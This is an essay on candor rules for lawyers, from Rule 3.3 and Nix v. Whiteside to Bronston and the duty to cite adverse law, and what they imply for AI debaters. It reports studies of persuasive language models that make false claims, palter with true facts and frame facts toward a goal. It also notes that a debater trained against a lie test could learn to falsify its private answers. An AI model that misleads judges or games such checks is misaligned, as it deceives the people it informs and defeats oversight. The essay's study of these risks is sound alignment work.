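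Under Rule 3.3(a)(3), a lawyer must refuse to offer documents or testimony that the lawyer knows to be false, whatever the client wants. The purpose is to stop the court from being misled, so a lawyer may produce a forged letter to prove that it is a forgery. If a witness is going to lie about one part of a story, the lawyer may still call the witness and ask only about the rest.

Both clauses depend on what the lawyer knows. Under the comment to the rule, lawyers should resolve doubts about evidence in the client's favour, though they cannot ignore an obvious falsehood. A lawyer who reasonably believes that a witness is lying, but doesn't know it, may therefore let the witness testify. Suppose a lawyer has ten doubtful witnesses, each 70 per cent likely to be lying. Refusing to call any of them would keep about seven liars out of court, but it would also keep out about three people who were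 telling the truth. The D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3*, the version for lawyers in Washington, explains that weighing the evidence is the court's job.

The lawyer may also refuse to call a doubtful witness, since weak evidence makes the lawyer look like a poor judge of evidence. But a defendant in a criminal trial decides whether to testify, unless the lawyer knows that the defendant will lie.

Lawyers face a stricter standard when they speak for themselves. Court papers mostly contain the client's assertions, and a lawyer usually needs no personal knowledge of them. But a lawyer who claims to know something, in a sworn statement or in open court, must know that it is true or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. For example, "The defendant was at home that night" in a court paper is the client's claim, but a lawyer who tells the court "I have checked his phone records, and he was at home"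 must have checked them.

| What the lawyer thinks | Stating it on the lawyer's own knowledge | Offering a witness who says it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes it after a diligent inquiry | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has not looked into it | Forbidden | Usually allowed |
| Reasonably believes it is false | Forbidden | Allowed, but the lawyer may refuse unless the witness is the accused |
| Knows it is false | Forbidden | Forbidden |

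Under Rule 3.1, as given in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§§ 3-503.1 to 3-503.9*, a lawyer may not bring a case or contest an issue without a non-frivolous basis in law and fact. An argument is frivolous only if the lawyer can make no good-faith case for it, so a lawyer may argue in good faith for changing the law or make an argument they expect to lose. Criminal defence lawyers have more freedom, because they may make the prosecution prove every element of the crime even when they have no case of their own.

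### The client who intends to lie

The ban is hardest to apply when the false evidence is the client's own testimony. In 1966 Monroe Freedman, the defender of client confidences, argued that a criminal defence lawyer may sometimes call a witness who the lawyer knows will commit perjury (lie under oath). He thought such a lawyer can't always meet three duties at once: to learn everything the client knows, to keep it secret, and to be candid with the court. He put candor last to protect the client's trust.

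In the later, fuller version of Freedman's view, the lawyer should first try to talk the client out of lying, and then try to withdraw from the case. If neither works, the lawyer should question the client as usual and rely on the testimony in the closing speech. Freedman did not allow the lawyer to rehearse the lie with the client.

Three federal judges, including Warren Burger, tried to have Freedman disbarred for these opinions. The charges failed after four months of hearings and deliberation, as Freedman recalled in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury* (2008). Twenty years after the lecture, Burger, by then Chief Justice, wrote the majority opinion in *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court case that dealt with the question.

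Emmanual Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love to death in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, during an argument over marijuana, and claimed self-defence. He told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced Love had one. The police found no gun, and Whiteside's companions had not seen one. About a week before the trial, Whiteside said for the first time that he had seen something "metallic" in Love's hand. When his lawyers asked why, he answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

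Robinson told Whiteside that self-defence required only a reasonable belief that he was in danger, so the claim did not depend on there being a gun. He also warned that if Whiteside lied, he would inform the court and try to withdraw, and that he might be allowed to challenge the testimony himself. Whiteside testified without mentioning anything metallic, and the jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He then argued that Robinson's threats had denied him his constitutional right to effective counsel.

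All nine justices rejected his claim. Burger wrote for five of them that the right to counsel does not entitle a defendant to a lawyer who will help with planned perjury. He compared Whiteside to a client who announces a plan to bribe jurors and who also could not insist on the lawyer's silence. The other four agreed only that losing the chance to lie was not the kind of harm that would justify overturning Whiteside's conviction. One of them, William Brennan, dismissed the majority's account of legal ethics as "pure discourse without force of law" because the states, not the Supreme Court, regulate lawyers.

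Harry Blackmun, writing for these four, opposed any blanket rule that defence lawyers must reveal or threaten to reveal a client's planned perjury. He thought the right response could depend partly on how certain the lawyer is. In Whiteside's case, the basis for that certainty was itself disputed. Whiteside later said he had told Robinson about a weapon at their first meeting, and an early written statement described Love pulling a pistol from under a pillow. The trial judge believed Robinson. Blackmun contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a lawyer told the judge that her client was going to lie but could give no basis for her belief, and the defendant then did not testify. According to *Client Confidences and Client Perjury*, an article about Whiteside's case, the justices asked how sure a lawyer has to be, but neither the oral argument nor the opinions gave a satisfactory answer.

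Robinson still did a lot for his client, presenting evidence that people had seen Love with a sawed-off shotgun on other occasions, that the police may have searched carelessly, and that Love's family had emptied the apartment soon afterwards. He said, "we tried to create a gun." He did not let anyone testify to having seen one that night, though building an impression out of true statements raises its own problems.

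The current rule puts the lawyer's remedies in order:

1. Before the testimony, the lawyer tries to persuade the client not to lie.
2. If that fails and the lawyer stays in the case, the lawyer refuses to offer the false testimony.
3. If the client lies on the stand anyway, the lawyer speaks to the client in private, explains the duty of candor and asks for help in correcting the testimony.
4. If the client refuses, the lawyer asks to withdraw, provided that withdrawing would undo the effect of the lie.
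5. If it would not, or the court does not allow it, the lawyer tells the court as much as is needed to put things right, even if the information is confidential.

The court may then tell the jury, order a new trial or do nothing. The lawyer's duty lasts until an appeal court upholds the final judgment or the time to appeal runs out. According to the comment, disclosure may feel like a betrayal to the client and may lead to a prosecution for perjury. But if the lawyer could never disclose a lie, a client could ignore the lawyer's advice and make the lawyer part of the fraud.

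The D.C. Bar's rule is less strict. A lawyer who can neither dissuade a criminal defendant from lying nor withdraw without seriously harming the defendant may let the defendant testify in narrative form. The lawyer may not ask questions that draw out the lie or rely on it in the closing argument. The ABA considered a similar approach for its criminal justice standards around 1980 but rejected it in the Model Rules.

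### What is left without a client

Freedman's exception depends on a client's confidences and right to testify, so it does not apply to an AI debater. The designers of a debate can therefore ban knowing falsehoods completely, without the compromises that lawyers have argued over since 1966.

The five remedies also reduce to one, since the debater must correct itself. Suppose the debater opposing the charge misreads Study C and says that poorer drivers would pay 4.2 per cent of their income, when the study's figure is 2.1 per cent. Two turns later it notices the mistake, but its opponent has not. A lawyer in this position would have to correct a material false statement, and the debater has even less reason to keep quiet.

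The distinction between a lawyer's own assertions and a client's applies differently to a debater, which has no client to speak for. Everything it asserts about the world is its own assertion and should meet the stricter standard. If the debater against the charge, which has not found Study B, says that nobody has measured traffic beyond the first year, it isn't lying. But under the lawyers' standard it could not say this on its own knowledge unless it had searched properly.

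The studies that a debater cites are more like witnesses. The statement "Study A found a fall of 18 per cent" is the debater's own and has to be correct. But the judge decides whether Study A measured traffic well, so a debater that suspects the traffic counters were faulty could still cite the study, while one that knows the data were invented could not. This tolerance is acceptable in court because the other side cross-examines doubtful witnesses. It is riskier in a debate where the judge can't assess traffic statistics, and it works only if the opponent can test the study.

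### Which claims can the ban reach?

Rule 3.3 covers statements of "fact or law", but a policy debate contains many other kinds of statement. The table sorts some claims that the city's judge might hear.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Can a ban on knowing falsehoods reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The 18 per cent fall has lasted" | Fact | Yes, because the debater for the charge has read Study B |
| "The charge will cut traffic" | Forecast | Only through the reasons and odds that the debater gives |
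| "Most residents think the charge is fair" | Fact about people's values | Yes, if the debater has seen a poll that shows otherwise |
| "The charge is fair because it takes the same share of everyone's income" | Value claim resting on a fact | Yes, the reason is false according to Study C |
| "The charge is fair" | Value claim | No |

A debater cannot know whether a forecast is true when making it, but can still lie about what the forecast is based on. Suppose the debater privately gives a 90 per cent chance that traffic will be at least slightly lower after three years, and a 10 per cent chance that it will be 18 per cent lower. Saying "The charge will cut traffic" is then ordinary advocacy, but "I estimate a 90 per cent chance of a lasting 18 per cent cut" is a false statement about the debater's own estimate, whatever happens to traffic later.

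The rule's ban on false statements of law is a useful guide to value claims. A lawyer may not tell the court that the state's highest court has adopted a principle when it hasn't, but Rule 3.1 lets the lawyer argue that it should, even if the lawyer expects to lose. Likewise, a debater may argue that fairness means charging everyone the same fee for the same road, but it may not claim that the city's policy defines fairness that way if it knows the policy doesn't.

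Some philosophers think that moral claims are true or false in the same sense as claims about traffic. If they are right, the ban could in principle cover "the charge is fair", but applying it would defeat the purpose of having two sides. The debater for the charge would vote against it, and if that is because it thinks the charge unfair, it would have to concede before the debate started. The minimum standard in Rule 3.1 suits value claims better. It requires an argument that somebody could make in good faith, and the argument that everybody should pay the same fee meets it even if the debater finds the argument about poorer drivers stronger.

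The ban is more awkward in debates about facts. In Irving and colleagues' example, one debater has to argue that a cat in a photograph is a dog. If it can see the cat, its assigned answer is a knowing falsehood, and a strict ban would leave it nothing to say. Criminal defence lawyers can avoid this problem by testing the prosecution's proof without claiming that the client is innocent. Similarly, the debater could point out that nobody has shown the animal's ears, without saying that it is a dog. Debaters on value questions seldom need to do this, because "the city should adopt the charge" is not a statement of fact.

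### How often do persuasive AI systems say false things?

The ban would matter little if AI systems rarely made false claims when arguing about policy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest relevant study. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers told the models to move people towards a set position on one of 707 issues, and measured opinions on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

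The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate their accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, the ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84).

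The most persuasive strategy was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were more accurate than not, but this strategy made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78 per cent under the others. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56 and 70 per cent in one experiment, and 72 and 82 per cent in another.

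Selecting for persuasiveness had a similar effect, and is closer to what debate training does. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade the listener most, and sent that reply. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by a small amount, 2.2 points. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers expected to be most persuasive were much less accurate. They made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, or between six and seven inaccurate claims. The average conversation had about 6 claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about one.

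Across all the conditions in the study, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. Persuasive models seem to make many claims, and some of the extra ones happen to be false. This is encouraging for a ban on false claims, because a debater that replaced them with true ones might be just as persuasive. But a debater on the weaker side may not have enough true claims to do this.

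*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found the same pattern and compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters included four world champions, and all were paid to research the issues in advance. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI systems were then as persuasive as debaters who had also been coached.

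The follow-up also found that listeners mostly didn't notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up". The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

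These listeners heard one persuader and no opponent, as a judge does in a consultancy, where one AI adviser argues for one answer. In a debate, an opponent could have challenged the false claims. But the listeners' poor record suggests that judges will do little to punish lies on their own, and an opponent with only a few short turns cannot answer 37 claims. Limiting the length of each turn, as Irving and colleagues proposed, would make false claims easier to contest.

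### Measuring what a debater knows

Both studies measured whether claims were accurate, not whether the models knew which ones were inaccurate, and Rule 3.3 depends on that difference. The results therefore can't be used to tell lies from bad guesses. The same version of GPT-4o was more accurate under other instructions, which could mean that it knew some of its claims were false, but a model told to supply many facts may also use obscure statistics that it doesn't know well.

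A lawyer's knowledge can be inferred from the circumstances, such as an email in which the client admits a document is forged. Developers can make similar inferences from the log of documents a debater opened. If Study B is in the log, the debater had access to the figure of 6 per cent. That is good evidence of knowledge but not proof, because a model can overlook a number in a long document.

The researchers could also give a fresh copy of the model the same three studies, assign it no side, and ask whether traffic was still down 18 per cent in the third year. If they ask 20 times in five wordings and the copy answers no 19 times, the debater's claim that the fall has lasted contradicts what the model says when it has no side to defend. If they also ask whether the charge made the air cleaner, and the copy answers yes 11 times and no 9 times, the model has no settled view, and neither answer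 in a debate would be a knowing falsehood. Carro and colleagues measured belief in much the same way in their 2025 study.

A ban based on a model's settled answers would not cover claims on which its answers vary, much as the lawyers' rule does not cover evidence that a lawyer merely doubts. Rewording changed at least one model's answer on more than half of Carro and colleagues' questions. Those questions asked for opinions, though, and answers about the contents of a study are probably more stable.

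A stable answer also may not reflect a belief. A model may repeat a common mistake 20 times, and it isn't lying if it then repeats that mistake in a debate. Or it may repeat a stock answer that its developer trained into it, which would show little about what it has worked out from the evidence. Stock answers are more likely on sensitive political questions than on a figure in a traffic study, so the method should work best on the factual claims that the ban can cover.

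The answers must come from a copy with the same information as the debater. If the fresh copy has not seen Study B, it may well say that the fall has lasted, which would make the debater's lie look sincere. Assigning a side can also change what a model says about the facts. A debater told to defend the charge might say that the fall has lasted, even when the researchers question it privately during the debate, while a copy with no assigned side says it has not. For a ban, the answer given without a side is the better measure, because it shows what the model could have told the judge.

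Even a small error rate makes a false accusation likely when a debater makes many claims. Suppose the test wrongly marks 2 per cent of honest claims as knowing falsehoods, and that its errors are independent. A debater that makes 37 honest claims then has a 53 per cent chance of at least one false accusation, since 1 − 0.98³⁷ ≈ 0.53. With 12 claims the chance is about 22 per cent. So one mismatch in a single debate is weak evidence of lying, but a model with a mismatch rate far above 2 per cent over thousands of debates is probably lying.

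The most serious problem appears when developers use the test in training. A debater that loses reward whenever its claims contradict its private answers can avoid the penalty either by no longer saying false things in debates or by giving false private answers. A sensible precaution is to put the private questions to a copy saved before debate training began and give it the same documents. That copy was never rewarded for distorting its answers to match a debate, but it may be weaker than the trained debater and miss things in the documents that the debater understood.

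Developers could avoid measuring belief by penalising every false claim, whether or not the debater knew it was false. The knowledge standard protects lawyers from punishment for honest mistakes and gives clients the benefit of the doubt, and a debater needs neither protection. But the penalty could also lead the debater to withhold claims that are probably true. Suppose it gains 1 point for every true claim and loses *p* points for every false one. It does best by making a claim only if its confidence is above *p*/(1 + *p*). With a penalty of 9 points, it will leave out everything that it is less than 90 per cent sure of. If it is right about 80 per cent of the claims that it is 80 per cent sure of, the judge would lose four true claims from that group for every false one kept out. If the debater could instead state its confidence, and were scored on whether that confidence was justified,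 the judge would hear those claims along with the doubt.

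## Can an advocate mislead a judge with true statements?

A debater that never makes a false claim can still mislead the judge. The debater arguing for the traffic charge can truthfully say "Traffic fell 18 per cent in the first year" and let the judge assume that the fall lasted, although it knows from Study B that most of it did not. The law punishes misleading true statements in some settings and tolerates them in others, and the reasons for the difference help show how strict a rule for debaters should be.

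### The film producer's Swiss bank account

Samuel Bronston owned a company that made films in Europe and kept bank accounts in several countries. After the company sought protection from its creditors, one creditor's lawyer questioned him under oath in 1966. The lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any, and Bronston answered, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had moved more than $180,000 through it.

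A jury convicted him of perjury, and the appeals court upheld the conviction because it considered deliberately giving half of the truth instead of a proper answer to be a lie. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Court accepted that in casual conversation people might take the answer to mean that Bronston never had a personal account. But the perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe, and Bronston had only implied that he never had an account.

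Burger also thought it would be unwise to stretch the statute. Honest witnesses under pressure often give answers that miss the question, and they might be afraid to testify if a jury could convict them for seeming to intend to mislead. Burger considered it the lawyer's job to ask the one further question that would have exposed Bronston's evasion. He cited Montesquieu, who wrote that the English punished perjury less severely than the French because an accused person in England could call witnesses too, so a false witness did less damage.

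The lawyer questioning Bronston could tell that the answer might be evasive, because he asked about Bronston and heard about the company. The trial judge had given the jury a different example, in which a person enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. Burger thought this answer was much worse because it sounds complete, so the questioner has no reason to press. He also doubted that it was even technically true.

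The words "in the first year" in the traffic claim are a faint clue that might prompt an alert opponent to ask about the third. But nobody had asked the debater a question. In a footnote, Burger explained that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing people who create a false impression out of selected truths, because they choose and arrange the statements themselves. A witness mostly says what the questioner asks for, but a debater chooses and arranges everything in its own speech, so *Bronston* is a poor reason to excuse it.

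In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished misleading statements from false ones. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $110,000 from a bank, then another $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, he disputed a bill for about $269,000, which included interest, and said he had borrowed $110,000. The lower courts upheld his conviction for making a false statement because his words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the statute bans only false statements. As an example of a statement that is misleading but true, the justices discussed a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died.

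Whether a statement is false still depends partly on context. Thompson conceded that the same words would have been false in answer to "did you borrow $269,000?" Legislators can also ban statements that are true but misleading. American securities law, for example, forbids people to obtain money through statements that mislead because they leave out a fact.

Lawyers speaking to a court also face a stricter standard than witnesses do. According to a comment to Rule 3.3 in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's text, failing to disclose something can be "the equivalent of an affirmative misrepresentation." The comment gives no examples, but *Virzi v. Grand Trunk Warehouse*, a 1983 federal case from Michigan, is a good one. A lawyer settled a claim without telling the court or the other side that his client had died. Nobody had asked him, but by appearing for the client he implied that the client was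 alive, and the judge set the settlement aside.

The designers of a debate could use both approaches. They could let the opponent ask questions such as "Do you know of any later measurement?" and require the debater to answer them directly. A knowingly false answer would break the ban on falsehoods, and a refusal would warn the judge. This is Burger's remedy, and it works only when the opponent thinks of the right question. Otherwise, the judge needs a rule about what the debater may imply.

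### Arguing for a conclusion the advocate knows is false

Criminal defence lawyers have the most freedom to imply things they know are untrue. In *United States v. Wade* (1967), Justice Byron White wrote that police and prosecutors must try to establish the truth, but that defence lawyers have "a different mission" and will normally make a truthful witness look confused or unsure if they can. White accepted that this often has little to do with finding the truth. He defended it because an innocent person is less likely to go to prison if the state must prove its case whatever the facts are.

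Harry Subin, a law professor, borrowed White's phrase for the title of a 1987 article arguing against the practice. He had once defended a man who privately admitted to him that he had committed the rape he was accused of, and had been prepared to suggest to the jury that the woman consented. Subin came to think this was wrong. Under his proposal, a lawyer who knows beyond a reasonable doubt that part of the prosecution's case is true may not try to refute it with evidence, cross-examination or argument. The lawyer would still check that the prosecution had enough proof and had obtained it lawfully.

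John Mitchell, a former defence lawyer, replied the same year with the example of a young woman accused of stealing a Christmas tree star. She has told her lawyer that she meant to steal it, but she carried it out of the shop in plain view with enough money in her pocket to pay for it. After the manager stopped her, he left to deal with a fire, and she did not run. Mitchell would not tell the jury that she forgot to pay. He would point to these facts, admit that she cried when she was stopped, and argue that the evidence shows only that she may have forgotten. He saw this as testing the prosecution's proof, and thought the prospect of such tests makes police and prosecutors more careful about whom they charge.

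Subin and Mitchell disagree partly about how jurors understand a lawyer's statements. "The evidence leaves room for a mistake" is true and "she forgot to pay" is false, but either one may lead a juror to believe that the defendant forgot. Mitchell has a good answer in a criminal trial. Jurors there must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, so whether the evidence leaves room for a mistake is exactly what they have to decide. Jurors who think there is a 75 per cent chance that she stole the star should acquit her.

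The American Bar Association's non-binding standards for criminal lawyers have tried to limit the inferences lawyers may argue for. Medwed's *Closing the Door on Misconduct* (2011) compares the 1993 edition with revisions that an ABA task force had proposed. Under the 1993 standards, both sides may argue any reasonable inference from the evidence but should not intentionally mislead the jury about the inferences it may draw. Under the proposed revisions, a prosecutor should not argue for inferences the prosecutor knows are untrue, while a defence lawyer should not argue for inferences that have no good-faith support in the record. Mitchell's speech would probably pass the test for defence lawyers, since the record supports the idea of a mistake, but a prosecutor could not make the equivalent argument.

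Medwed describes a case that shows why prosecutors need the stricter limit. In 1990, DNA tests showed that semen found on a murdered schoolgirl had not come from Jeffrey Deskovic, the sixteen-year-old accused of raping and killing her. The prosecutor told the jury that it probably came from a classmate with whom she had had consensual sex, and presented her note to "Freddy" as a love letter. Nothing else suggested such a relationship, and the classmate had an alibi for that afternoon. The jury convicted Deskovic. In 2006, after he had spent fifteen years in prison, the DNA matched another man, who confessed.

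Neither side in a policy debate has a good claim to the freedom that defence lawyers have. A criminal court accepts some wrong acquittals to avoid wrong convictions, but a city that wrongly rejects a useful charge may be as badly off as one that adopts a useless one. A debater opposing the charge can still do something like Mitchell's test by pointing out that one year of data is too little to show a lasting effect, which is true and relevant. If the city wants proposals to meet a high standard of proof, perhaps because they restrict people's freedom, it can tell the judge so, and the debaters can argue about whether the proposal meets that standard without anyone having to argue for something they know is false.

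The ABA's commentary on defence lawyers also covers a tactic that would be easy to use in a debate. A lawyer is allowed to point out that the prosecution failed to call a witness or produce a piece of evidence, but this may be a misrepresentation if the lawyer knows that the evidence is missing only because the rules kept it out. The debater for the charge could similarly say, "My opponent has offered no evidence that the fall in traffic faded." This is true, but the debater knows that such evidence exists and why the judge hasn't seen it.

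### How models mislead with true facts

Experiments suggest that language models can mislead people even when instructed to stick to the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-checker with web access rated 91 per cent of the theories as false. Participants rated their belief in the theory on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

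In the third of the four experiments, 818 people talked to GPT-4o, which was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for a theory, belief in the theory rose by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 points in an earlier experiment where the same model was allowed to lie. The instruction to be truthful therefore removed more than half of this effect, but it did not significantly reduce the model's ability to talk people out of a theory.

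Some of the reduction came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other way. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as in the earlier experiment.

Even with the instruction, the fact-checker rated 5.9 per cent of the claims made for the theories as false, compared with 22.8 per cent in the earlier experiment, so this was not a pure test of misleading with truths. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues describe the model as paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. It could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context or put two facts side by side so that they seemed connected. The participants heard no opponent who might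 have supplied the missing context, and the researchers had chosen people who were open to persuasion either way.

Persuaders who are free to lie rarely limit themselves to misleading truths. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers 3,563 conversations in which a human or an AI system tried to persuade somebody to choose an answer. Only 51 (1.4 per cent) contained misleading but technically true statements and no false ones. Conversations with misleading statements had about 1.6 times the odds of success, after adjusting for the other recorded tactics. This is a correlation and may arise because better persuaders use more tactics. A debater forbidden to state falsehoods would have more reason to rely on misleading truths, so the 1.4 per cent rate is not reassuring.

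*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested how models present a fixed set of facts when they have a goal. Each of its 160 scenarios, in areas such as finance, health care and public policy, gave the model six facts to treat as true, three for a decision and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts for the person making the decision, once with neutral instructions and once on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up. The instructions did not ask the models to mislead anyone.

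The models included 99.6 per cent of the unfavourable facts with neutral instructions and 98.5 per cent with a goal. With a goal, they changed the order and wording of the facts rather than leaving many out. Giannouris and colleagues compared the position of each favourable fact with that of each unfavourable one, which makes nine pairs when a summary contains all three favourable and three unfavourable facts. On average, the favourable fact came first in roughly one more pair out of nine with a goal than with neutral instructions.

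A small language model also rated each mention of a fact as helping the institution's goal (1), neutral (0) or hurting it (−1). The average rating rose by about 0.2 when the summarising model had a goal, and it rose for all twelve configurations. One example of favourable wording is "just $8,900" for a cost of up to $8,900. Most models showed almost no distortion in the legal scenarios, perhaps because legal topics make them more cautious.

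These scores measure the summaries, not how much readers' decisions changed. They probably also understate how much a debater would leave out. Six short facts fit easily into a summary, but a debater with a few short turns has to omit most of what it has read, and training rewards it for omitting whatever hurts its side. Giannouris and colleagues also cite a 2025 study closer to policy work, by Dogra and colleagues, in which language models wrote truthful legislative amendments that hid who was meant to benefit.

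Order and wording matter less in a debate than in a summary, because an opponent can answer "just $8,900" with "almost $9,000". Leaving out context matters more, because an opponent can only supply context that it has. Debaters can also select and frame truths in different ways and still lead the judge to the same correct verdict.

### Three possible rules

Debate designers could ban only false statements, ban statements meant to mislead as well, or hold the debater responsible for any false impression. The table shows how each rule applies to the claim "Traffic fell 18 per cent in the first year."

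| Rule | Debater that has read Study B | Debater that has not | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal truth: every statement must be true | Allowed | Allowed | Compare the claim with Study A |
| Intended belief: no statement may be meant to make the judge believe something the debater thinks is false | Forbidden if the debater wants the judge to think the fall lasted | Allowed | Find out what the debater thinks and what it wants the judge to conclude |
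| Net impression: the judge must not end up with a false picture | Forbidden unless the debater corrects the picture | Forbidden | Ask test readers what they now believe and compare it with all the studies |

Literal truth is the easiest rule to check, since somebody only has to look up the figure. *Bronston* and *Thompson* also hold witnesses and borrowers only to this rule under the particular statutes in those cases. But under it, the city's judge would still expect a lasting fall in traffic three times as large as Study B found. Costello and colleagues' third experiment came close to testing this rule. It cut the model's power to mislead by more than half, a substantial benefit, but much of that power remained.

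Researchers could measure the harm directly by checking the net impression. They could give the debater's speech to 50 people and ask how far traffic was down in the third year. If 35 of them say about 18 per cent, the speech has misled most of its readers. But a debater that had never seen Study B would fail this test too, without being dishonest. A rule based on the test would also make each debater responsible for everything the judge ends up believing, including errors that come from the opponent's omissions. A debater trained under that rule would learn to give both sides, which would leave little reason to have two debaters.

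The rule also can't be applied to the value part of the question. Test readers can be wrong about traffic in the third year, but nobody can score whether their impression of the charge's fairness is correct.

The rule about intended belief comes closest to what people object to in a misleading truth, and Anthropic's standard against creating false impressions through technically true statements is similar. But intentions are hard to establish, as Burger warned when he refused to let juries guess at a witness's intentions. In the study of 3,563 conversations, the people and AI systems who labelled them agreed less about misleading statements than about anything else, with a score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

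The rule proposed for prosecutors suggests a way around this problem. It forbids arguing for an inference that the speaker knows is false, so it replaces the question of intention with two easier questions of fact: what the claim implies, and whether the debater knew the implication was false.

For the traffic claim, researchers could show the speech to 20 readers and ask each whether traffic was still down by about 18 per cent in the third year. Suppose 16 say yes. The researchers then put the same question to a copy of the debater with no assigned side, as in the test for lying. If the copy consistently answers no, the debater has argued for something its own information contradicts and has broken the rule, whatever it intended. A debater that had not read Study B would pass, because its copy would not have read it either.

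Readers would probably agree more often about a specific question like this than about whether a statement is "misleading", though nobody seems to have tested this. Each important claim needs its own question and its own readers, so researchers could check only a sample of debates. They should write each question without knowing which side the claim supports, since a loaded question could make almost any claim look misleading.

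The debater could follow the rule by saying "Traffic fell 18 per cent in the first year, though much of that fall later disappeared." It could also drop the figure and argue for the charge on other grounds, such as the money it would raise. The rule limits what a debater may imply, so requiring it to mention Study B would take a separate duty of disclosure. But the rule would forbid the debater from saying that its opponent has offered no evidence that the fall faded, because most judges would take this to mean that no such evidence exists.

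Even this rule would allow some misleading framing. According to Study C, the charge takes 2.1 per cent of poorer drivers' income and 0.4 per cent of other drivers'. The debater against the charge can say that poorer drivers would pay about five times as large a share, and the debater for it can say that the difference is only 1.7 percentage points. Both statements are true, and a judge could hear either without forming a false belief, but the first makes the burden sound much heavier. If debaters had to give the two original figures whenever they used a ratio or a difference, the judge could work out both, and each debater could still stress whichever one helped its side.

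## When must an advocate volunteer what hurts their own side?

A ban on misleading hints would still let the debater arguing for the traffic charge rely on points other than traffic and never mention Study B. A duty to volunteer unwelcome information would require the debater to disclose the study. Lawyers have such a duty for unfavourable law, but with few exceptions they can leave unfavourable facts for the other side to raise.

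### The duty to cite adverse law

Rule 3.3(a)(2) requires a lawyer to tell the court about any legal authority from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows is directly adverse to the client's position and that opposing counsel has not disclosed. Lawyers have argued about almost every part of this rule.

The ABA's *Appellate Lawyers and the Truth* (2016) defines legal authority to include statutes, regulations, local ordinances and administrative rulings as well as court decisions. Textbooks and law review articles don't count, however damaging they are to the advocate's case.

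The controlling jurisdiction is usually the state whose courts are hearing the case or, in federal court, the local district or circuit. Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court always count. The phrase is usually read to include decisions that the court doesn't have to follow, though lawyers often misread it as "controlling authority", which covers only binding decisions. Glenn (2019), in *Persuasion Through Candor*, an article for Colorado lawyers, includes decisions on the same point by lower courts and courts of equal rank. But the North Carolina State Bar's *2018 Formal Ethics Opinion 2* (2018) limits the duty to authority that controls the court hearing the case.

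Lawyers ordinarily need not cite decisions from other states, but some courts hold that a lawyer who relies on a favourable out-of-state decision must also cite unfavourable ones. The ABA chapter would apply this rule sparingly. It accepts criticism of a lawyer who picks one case from another state and ignores a contrary case from that same state, but it would not require the lawyer to mention that a different state's courts disagreed.

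The lawyer must actually know of the authority and know that it is adverse, so careless research does not break this rule. Susan Saab Fortney, a law professor interviewed by the ABA Journal, agrees with this requirement but thinks it makes the rule hard to enforce. If opposing counsel missed a decision, it is difficult to prove that the other lawyer had found it. Some published cases therefore involve lawyers who failed to cite a case they had worked on.

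"Directly adverse" has caused the most trouble. In 1935 the ABA's ethics committee decided that lawyers must disclose adverse decisions unknown to their opponents. A member later asked the committee to reconsider, and in Formal Opinion 280 (1949) it limited the duty to decisions that are directly adverse. But it refused to limit the duty to decisions that settle the case. The committee applied it to any decision that contradicts a proposition of law on which the lawyer expressly relies, if the judge would reasonably consider the decision important. It gave three questions as a test:

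1. Should the court clearly consider the decision that opposing counsel has overlooked?
2. Would a reasonable judge feel that a lawyer who argued the contrary without mentioning the decision had lacked candor and fairness?
3. Might the judge feel misled by an implied claim that the lawyer knew of no adverse authority?

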